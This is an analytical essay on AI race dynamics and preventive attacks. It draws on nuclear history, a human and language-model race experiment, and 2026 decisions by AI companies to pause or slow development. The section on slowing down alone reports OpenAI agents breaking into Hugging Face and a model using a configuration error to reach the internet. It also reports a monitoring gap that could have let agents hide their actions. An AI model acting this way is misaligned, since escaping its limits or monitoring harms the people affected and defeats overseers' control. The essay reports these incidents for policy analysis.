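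Such a government would probably begin with a limited attack of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe. The United States might be able to win an all-out war with China but be unwilling to lose a major city, so a rival could hope that it would not retaliate too severely for an attack on American data centres. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes, and finally nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the country.

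The cost of a limited attack is therefore mostly the chance that it leads to a nuclear war. Suppose that Belmar's leaders consider nuclear war and domination by Ardia equally bad, and that they don't mind much about anything else. They think that Ardia will dominate them with probability q if they do nothing. An attack has a chance s of preventing this, and a chance r of starting a nuclear war. They attack when

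(1 − r)(1 − q + sq) > 1 − q,

so the highest risk of nuclear war that they will accept is sq/(1 − q + sq). The table gives this risk for several beliefs.

| Chance of domination if Belmar does nothing | Attack has a 20% chance of working | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| **30%** | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| **70%** | 32% | 54% | 65% |

If Belmar's leaders see only a 10% chance of domination, a small risk of nuclear war is enough to stop them. If they see a 70% chance, they will order an attack that has a 50% chance of failing, even at a 50% risk of nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes obstacles to attacking hundreds of sites, and these are a reason to look at the 20% column rather than the others.

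The risk Belmar's leaders would accept also depends on how bad they think domination would be. If they think it only half as bad as nuclear war, the 18% in the middle of the table falls to 8%. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Leaders who believed this would accept higher risks than those in the table.

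In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already in conflict with the United States, and neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Fearon, too, worries less about an attack in peacetime than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

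### How likely is an attack?

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in this sequence, assuming that the United States is ahead of China. The estimates start with a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. In that case, Delaney sees a 60% chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that threats or attacks would slow the race, as supporters of MAIM hope.

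The same figures imply a 42% chance of a damaging attack, and a 17% chance that the United States would suffer one and refuse to back down. These estimates seem to conflict with Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely, but much of the difference is in what they are estimating. Delaney counts cyberattacks and secret sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut cables, and a United States that refused to back down might simply move its data centres underground. Such an attack or response could start a war but would not itself be one.

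Delaney gives several reasons why China might not attack even if it was afraid. It might believe it can catch up, or fear American retaliation. It might also never find the right moment, because an American company can add computing power a little at a time and no single addition looks worth a war. Delaney still thinks attacks are possible, since a government that has drawn no clear line can still react, and its rival can't be sure when it will. China could also begin with small acts of sabotage to show that it was serious.

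Rendall and colleagues don't estimate numerically how likely states are to risk war over AI. They think states would be especially likely to do so if they could see that a rival's leading AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Such evidence would remove two of the strongest reasons for peace by making it much harder to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or AI research as harmless.

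### Why the leader might attack

In most of these arguments, the state that is behind attacks the one in front. Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios for how preventive pressure might lead to war, and found that a state was relatively more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. With the United States in the lead, that makes Washington more likely to attack than Beijing, although neither is likely to.

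One reason may be that the leader has seen AGI work. In an earlier example, Belmar stayed at peace because it thought Ardia's system had only an even chance of working. Once the system works, Ardia knows what it will lose when Belmar builds its own, so it may attack where Belmar held back.

The leader may also find it easier to win, because a state with AGI may be able to use it to sabotage its rival's laboratories and defend its own. A state without AGI has to attack a rival that can probably hit back just as hard.

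But a monopoly is worth fighting for only if it brings a large advantage. If Fearon is right that AGI can't overcome nuclear weapons, the leader loses less when its rival catches up, and it could still lose several cities if it attacked. It could also try to stay ahead without a war by improving its AI.

The first version of the paper says that preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly, while the RAND version says this of preventive attacks. Both call the probability of war low. The RAND wording is easier to believe, since a leader might sabotage a rival's laboratories without intending or expecting a war.

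The finding also suggests that rivals' ability to catch up quickly has mixed effects on the risk of war. If Belmar expects to copy Ardia's AGI within a year, it has less reason to attack while Ardia is building it. But Ardia then has only a year to stop Belmar by force before it loses its monopoly.

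## What past rivalries and experiments show

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, advocates of preventive war never got a serious hearing, probably because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. That aversion can't fully explain the restraint, since Eisenhower raised the possibility of such a war in his 1953 letter. The destruction a war would cause might also explain it, because in Powell's model no shift in power makes a sufficiently destructive war worth fighting.

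### How often fear of decline has led to war

Estimates of how common preventive war has been differ widely. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle casualties. His best estimate is that 29% of them, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. Other ways of coding the data give 19% to 33%.

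Lindley counts a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the status quo attacked a "revisionist" state, meaning one that wanted to change it. He takes these labels from existing databases, which don't record how close the feared attack was, so he can't separate preemption from prevention. His rule also ignores whether either side was growing stronger. It would miss a war in which the attacker wanted new territory but also acted out of fear of its rival's growth, and it would include a war in which a contented state attacked a revisionist one for some unrelated reason.

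One of his findings does fit the power-shift explanation. The states that started these wars had less than half the combined power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers were at least twice as strong as their victims. Lindley takes this as a sign of desperation. He had earlier found that attackers of all kinds won 73% of their wars in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945, and he suspects that leaders have become worse at judging their chances. But a defeat doesn't always mean that leaders misjudged their chances, because a declining state may knowingly start a war it will probably lose if it expects to do even worse by waiting.

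Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause a preventive war are extremely rare. Taylor could still be right about motives, since leaders can fear a shift that never comes.

Monteiro and Debs also point out that the usual models can't explain why Germany and Japan fought the Second World War, since both were rising and a rising state should want peace until it is stronger. They argue that a dominant state can't credibly promise not to use its control of trade and raw materials to squeeze a weaker one. Suppose Belmar leaves half its factories unbuilt because it expects Ardia to take most of the profits. If the lost output costs the two countries more than a war would, they may fight, even if Belmar is getting stronger. A leader that restricts its rival's access to advanced chips to avoid being overtaken could therefore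 give the rival a new reason to fight.

Chadefaux asks why a rising state wouldn't give up some of the weapons that frighten its neighbour. In his basic model, states that can bargain over the sources of their power never go to war, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. His best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet missiles in Cuba would have greatly strengthened the Soviet Union's bargaining position once they were ready to fire, and the two sides avoided war by negotiating over the missiles. But such bargains can fail if one side cares more about the future than the other, or if a third country's interests get in the way. They can also fail if they don't address what the other side fears. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister pulled his troops back ten kilometres from the German border, but war came within days. The retreat made a surprise French attack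 harder but did nothing about Germany's fear of Russia's growth.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Bombing a rival's nuclear laboratories is much like what Belmar did to Ardia's data centres. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted an attack, in peacetime or in war, if the state meant to delay its target in getting nuclear bombs.

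Most attacks on nuclear facilities happened during wars that had started for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The wartime attacks are often poor examples of prevention. Iranian jets hit Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980 on their way home from another raid. Iraq then bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr several times as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, as Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

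Horschig's replication data for *Turning a Blind Eye* cover preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023. Assassinations were the most common, followed by airstrikes and sabotage, and attacks became more frequent over time. If AI followed the same pattern, the first preventive attacks would more likely target researchers than data centres.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country if it was highly autocratic, had different foreign policy interests from theirs, or had fought them before. The estimated effect of past fighting is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues got the same estimate in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculation, but it does not test whether the cases were well chosen.

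### Why some governments attacked and others held back

The table compares eight cases on the terms of Powell's model.

| Possible attacker and target | Expected shift | Expected cost of attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States and Soviet Union, 1945–1950s** | End of the American monopoly | War with a great power | No attack |
| **United States and China, early 1960s** | A fifth nuclear power, hostile to Washington | Too high, in officials' view | No attack; China tested a bomb in 1964 |
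| **Soviet Union and China, 1969** | Growth of a small existing arsenal | Possible nuclear retaliation | No attack |
| **Israel and Iraq, 1981** | Bombs that Israel expected to be their target | Low: one reactor, not yet running | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| **India and Pakistan, 1982–87** | A Pakistani bomb | Foreign condemnation, perhaps war | India dropped its plans |
| **United States and North Korea, 1994** | A North Korean bomb | Possibly a major war | A deal that later collapsed |
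| **Israel and Syria, 2007** | A Syrian bomb | Low: one reactor, not yet running | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| **Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025** | An Iranian bomb | Iranian missiles and allied militias | Both countries bombed Iranian sites |

The Syrian reactor comes closest to a controlled comparison, because two governments considered bombing the same building. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the raid would be militarily easy, but he expected severe "blowback" for bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification. Israel then bombed it alone. The target was easy for both, but Syria had fought several wars against Israel, and a Syrian bomb would have changed Israel's position far more than America's, so the power-shift explanation predicts that Israel would be more willing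 to attack. Bush may also have guessed that Israel would act if he refused, in which case he was free-riding on Israel's attack.

Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor shows how a deadline can encourage an attack. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that the reactor would start running within months, and that bombing it after that would have spread radiation over Baghdad. Waiting would have made the attack much more harmful and brought Iraq closer to the bomb Israel feared. A company that switches on another thousand chips creates no comparable deadline for its rivals.

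The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards. But inspectors later reported that Iraq had been keeping to its safeguards agreement. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attacks can also drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. During the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear sites because Washington didn't know they existed or where they were.

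It is harder to say how much the expected consequences of an attack hold governments back. In the 2009 draft of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation didn't deter attacks, and that states accept serious consequences when they feel threatened enough. But in Fuhrmann's account of individual cases, American officials decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and India decided against attacking Pakistan partly because it feared condemnation. The cases seem the better guide here, because there have been few attacks and a statistical analysis can easily miss expected harm that only the officials involved could estimate.

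Some disputes also came close to war. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and India abandoned them only at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks an attack could well have led to war. William Perry, the American defence secretary during the North Korean crisis, later said his government had been ready to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme. Counting only the wars that happened therefore underestimates how often governments have felt this pressure. Fear of an attack may also have led some governments to end their programmes quietly, which is the effect Debs and Monteiro expect a credible threat to have.

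Iran is the most instructive case, partly because Fuhrmann and Kreps made a forecast about it in 2012. They argued that an attack was less likely than the news suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly, and because Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, perhaps including secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild them quickly. There was no attack for thirteen years. Then, in June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in.

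The sites were still scattered in 2025, but the other circumstances had changed. Israel and Iran had fired directly on each other's territory twice in 2024, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that was expected to retaliate on Iran's behalf. In Powell's model, a government can turn from peace to attack because it expects to lose less by fighting, even if its rival is advancing no faster than before. War also settles the matter in Powell's model, but the bombing did not, since Iran and the United States were in conflict again by March 2026.

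Fuhrmann lists no peacetime strike on a country that already had nuclear weapons. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear plants during a border crisis in 1969, but neither attack happened. The only attack he lists on a nuclear-armed country came during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and they landed far from it. This record is probably the best historical reason to doubt that China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres in peacetime, but it gives much less reason to doubt that they would sabotage them.

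All of the non-nuclear countries that were attacked were authoritarian. Fuhrmann thinks this is because other governments expect autocrats to be more reckless with nuclear weapons. Being a democracy may not protect an American AI project, since Beijing has no particular reason to find democracies reassuring. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967 even though Israel was a democracy.

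### Corners cut in the nuclear arms race

The nuclear arms race also offers evidence that rivals will accept a danger to everyone to get ahead. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were wrong, but Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists kept worrying until they tested the first bomb in 1945. They attribute the decision to build it partly to fear that Nazi Germany was developing one too.

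The race with Germany helped start the project, but it can't explain why the physicists went ahead with the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier, in May 1945. The United States was still at war with Japan, but Japan was not close to building a bomb.

President Eisenhower more clearly traded safety for speed. He authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case communications broke down and they couldn't reach him. He knew this raised the risk that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war. He kept the decision secret, so it couldn't have deterred a Soviet attack, and Stafford and colleagues conclude that he wanted only to improve his chances of winning a war. Both superpowers faced similar choices over how many missiles to keep on high alert and whether to fit warheads with locks that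 require a code.

Eisenhower's decision to let commanders act alone fits either explanation of why races are dangerous. Like a free-rider, he accepted a risk to the whole world to gain an advantage for his own side. But he did so because he feared an attack, and without that fear he would have had little reason to take the risk.

Stafford and colleagues also mention pathogens that escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and American cyberweapons that criminals stole and used. American and Soviet early-warning systems repeatedly reported attacks that weren't happening. Any system quick enough to catch a real attack will sometimes be wrong, so a false alarm doesn't prove neglect. The danger came from pairing such systems with missiles that had to be launched within minutes.

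None of these false alarms led to a nuclear war, but that is weak evidence of how safe the arms race was. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one. If it had been 0.1% a year, the world would have had a 92% chance. A tenfold difference in the yearly risk only about doubles the chance of avoiding a war over that period.

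### People playing the race game

Nobody can test whether Eisenhower would have been more careful without a Cold War rival, but an experiment can vary the danger while keeping everything else the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had people play an AI race in pairs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, reanalyses the results for 341 players and repeats the experiment with language models. Domingos and Han are among its co-authors, so it isn't an independent check.

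Each round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Unsafe also earns more points that round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earns 1 and 0.6 in the same cases. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level.

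The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser keeps its points and faces no risk. For a race of nine rounds, a player's expected points are:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always choose Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
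| **Both always choose Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Only this player is Unsafe, in every round** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Only this player is Unsafe, in one round** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

Even at the highest risk, choosing Unsafe for one round against a Safe rival raises a player's expected result from 59 to 99, because a half-step lead is enough to win the whole prize. The rival can cancel the lead by also choosing Unsafe once, and the leader may then want to choose Unsafe again.

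Domingos and Han built a theoretical model in which strategies that do well spread through a population. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction, it predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and only 2% at the highest. People playing the game instead chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average over the first five rounds. The comparison that Domingos and Han had planned in advance, between the two higher risks, showed no clear difference in how often they chose it.

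The rival's last choice mattered more. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round or if they were behind, and their first choice also tended to carry over into later rounds. Copying an opponent's Unsafe choice resembles the retaliation in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, and choosing Unsafe when behind resembles the laggard's gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Players' taste for gambling, measured in a separate test before the race, predicted almost nothing about how often they chose Unsafe.

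The game could understate or overstate how much risk developers would take in a real AI race. As in *To regulate or not*, a setback hurts only the player who took the risks. Real developers would bear only part of the harm, so they would have less reason to be careful. But the players risked points, not lives, and knew the exact odds. Unlike Ardia and Belmar, they also earned more by rushing together than by being careful together in every round. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competition for a prize leads people to take risks than that they ignore harm to others.

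The game also can't test the power-shift explanation, because a player who falls behind can only speed up, not attack the leader, and the loser misses out only on the prize.

### Language models playing the race game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, and each produced 60 sequences of play. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 17% of the first five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22% and Claude Opus 5 in 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average, while three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

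The models played very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, much as the theoretical model predicts, but people did not play this way. Claude Sonnet 5 was most like people in responding mainly to its opponent's previous move. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while almost all of the sequences from the two Claude models fit two patterns that each began with both players choosing Safe.

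A model's average is also a poor guide to how it would behave under other instructions. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions of their company executive's attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let AI agents decide how much to test would in effect be choosing its own level of caution when it wrote their instructions.

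It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In another trial they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and told the model various stories about the game. Six of the stories changed its behaviour when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, though the game was identical. They didn't report quiz results for the seven models in the main comparison, which may understand the game better.

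They also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two smaller OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added, although Armstrong and colleagues' model would usually predict that. But the points for each round also changed with the number of players, so these races can't isolate the effect of extra competitors.

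## What companies and governments have done

The players in the race game risked only points, while AI companies risk billions of dollars. The companies also explain their decisions publicly, but those explanations are partly advertising, so their actions are better evidence.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy set levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version without the promise to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main justification was a collective action problem. The danger depends on what every leading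 developer does, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down.

The free-riding explanation predicts this. A company gives up little by promising to stop alone while dangerous capabilities are years away, but it would give up a lot by keeping that promise once they are close and rivals are a few months behind. However, a company that just wanted to get out of a burdensome promise would give the same justification.

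In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change to Anthropic's policy, an Anthropic employee writes that the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic had in effect promised to be careful as long as others were, which is how a player in a coordination game behaves.

Anthropic still held models back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company, cites a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought this had probably lost it a large part of a lead of several months. So Anthropic accepted a damaging delay in the same months that it stopped promising to accept one. Dropping the promise still hurt rivals, because a company deciding whether to hold back needs to know beforehand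 what the others will do.

### Slowing down alone

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down on its own, which no company would do if the race were a simple prisoner's dilemma.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after failures of its own. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The company then paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and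 resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026).

These steps were expensive, but they protected OpenAI from losses. It has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a company whose product breaks into other people's computers can lose customers and lawsuits. Free-riders do try to prevent harm to themselves. In the old apartment building, a household whose kitchen has burned will replace its own wiring but stop once its flat is safe enough.

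It is hard to say whether OpenAI stopped too soon. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs.

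Anthropic's delay is a better test because, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It had moved dozens of technical employees into safety and similar work and was moving more than 100 others.

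Even so, Anthropic's concern about its own losses may explain much of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and attributed it to the danger of theft. The weights are probably Anthropic's most valuable property, but a thief could also strip out the safeguards and use the model to attack other people. Securing the weights therefore protects both the company and the public, and we can't tell from the delay which mattered more.

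Anthropic's prospectus also warns that a serious incident involving any leading AI could bring public backlash and new regulation that would harm the company's business, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports. A careful company therefore has a commercial reason to want rules for careless competitors, even if their accidents hurt nobody outside the firms that caused them.

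Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival that gave up six weeks would lose about half its lead.

Tech Trenches doubts that the sacrifice was that great. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the morning Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose about 7%, though index funds had to buy them that day.

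If investors reward visible caution, a company keeps some of the benefit of being careful, which reduces the free-riding problem. Amodei makes a similar argument about recruiting in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he announced the delay. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits praise a practice only to fit in. Insincere praise might influence a rival just as much. But applicants can reward only what they hear about, and few will know how thoroughly a company tested a model before using it internally.

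### Promises that depend on rivals

Most of the companies' offers depend on what the others do. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to slow down if every rival did the same. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. One of the immediate objections listed in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves.

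That objection doesn't account for the reason for asking. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, a company can want everyone to slow down and still lose by slowing down alone.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow.

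Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. In *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), the Indian broadcaster ETV Bharat reported that he cited a delay Meta had chosen for itself and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Leaving such delays to each company would be reasonable if each bore most of the harm that its own models could do, but it is a poor answer to a shared hazard.

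A company may hurry because it fears being left behind or because it hopes to get ahead while others hold back. In a coordination game only the fear matters, so a company that promises to slow down if others do will want to keep its word. In a prisoner's dilemma the hope matters too, so the company will want to break its word once the others have slowed down, unless they can retaliate.

Amodei's November essay gives a rough idea of how much rivals affect a developer's decisions. He wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, will wait 14 days as an experiment.

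An invented example can reproduce that gap. Suppose the first day of waiting gives a company 10 points of safety benefit, and each further day gives 0.1 points less than the one before. Each day, the company also loses 2 points from delayed income and another 6.6 from falling behind if rivals aren't waiting too. A company waiting alone stops after about 14 days, when the daily benefit has fallen to 8.6 points. If everyone has to wait, it doesn't fall behind and prefers to wait about 80 days.

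Now take away the law and ask how long the company would choose to wait.

| | Rivals wait 14 days | Rivals wait 80 days |
|---|---|---|
| **A day's lead gains as much as a day's lag costs** | 14 days | 14 days |
| **A lead is worth nothing** | 14 days | 80 days |

In the first row, the company waits 14 days whatever its rivals do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and an agreement to wait 80 days needs enforcement. In the second row, the company waits as long as its rivals do, so any common wait between 14 and 80 days can last once every company trusts the others to keep to it.

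Companies mostly talk about fear of falling behind. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. That plan is awkward because the company's chief executive wants to limit such work, though he objects most strongly to AI that builds its successor with no human involved. A company afraid of losing would make both statements, but one that hoped to get ahead would probably write much the same in a public filing.

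Being ahead clearly has some value. Amodei writes that a company can raise standards elsewhere more easily if it is in front, and that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. A rule that slows everyone equally also protects whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Amodei leads the company that is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares.

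Amodei's proposals also go beyond what a coordination game would require. Inspectors can give careful companies confidence in one another, but he also wants the authorities to be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. He evidently expects some developers to cheat even if they know the others are complying. One such company is enough to prevent the rest from coordinating, since they will rush if they expect it to rush. The evidence therefore suggests that at least some developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, while Anthropic and OpenAI could be in either game.

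Evaluators have provided some of the confidence they were meant to provide. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic, and in November it published findings that AI was helping the company improve its models nearly twice as fast, which a rival would want to know. But matching a pledge is much easier than carrying it out, and thezvi writes that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

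Critics also think the voluntary steps are too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the older models while they wait.

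### Whether the rivals slowed down

Google did not visibly slow down while the others paused. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have been free-riding on the others' caution. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's AI adds to the danger, so a company that is behind races until it catches up, even if both companies want a safe pace. If Google was behind, it could therefore have wanted a safe pace too. However, Google claimed that the last of the four models ranked first on an index of coding agents, so it may already have been close to the front.

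Musk suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public even if research continued. Anthropic has done something similar by pausing the general release of new frontier models. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it also hides how far a company's research has advanced, which could make rivals more suspicious unless someone inside the company can report on it.

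The companies' growing caution fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than Tan's, in which a larger catastrophe never makes waiting more attractive to a player whose rival is about to deploy. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. His estimate of the harm went up, and his company slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals. One company's conduct over a few months is a small sample, and its own losses could explain some of it.

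### Keeping chips from China

A government that fears a rival's growth can block exports the rival needs to grow. In October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the controls were meant to slow China's progress, and American policy had by then come to focus on the danger that China might reach AGI first and use it for strategic advantage.

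The US government stopped its own producers from selling, which makes sense if it cares more about what the buyer could do later than about the sale. Ordinary trade rivalry explains this badly, because a government in a trade dispute usually keeps out foreign goods to protect its own producers.

Under the power-shift explanation, export controls serve the same purpose as a preventive war, which is to stop a rival from gaining power, but with less destruction. Suppose Ardia leads, Belmar is catching up by using Ardia's chips, and war would destroy a tenth of the income. If both countries are patient, a shift in power of more than about 11 percentage points in either direction leads to war.

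| Ardia's policy | Expected change in Belmar's chance of winning | Who has reason to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **It sells its best chips** | Up 20 points | Ardia |
| **It sells weaker chips** | Up 8 points | Nobody |
| **It sells no chips, and Belmar falls behind** | Down 15 points | Belmar |

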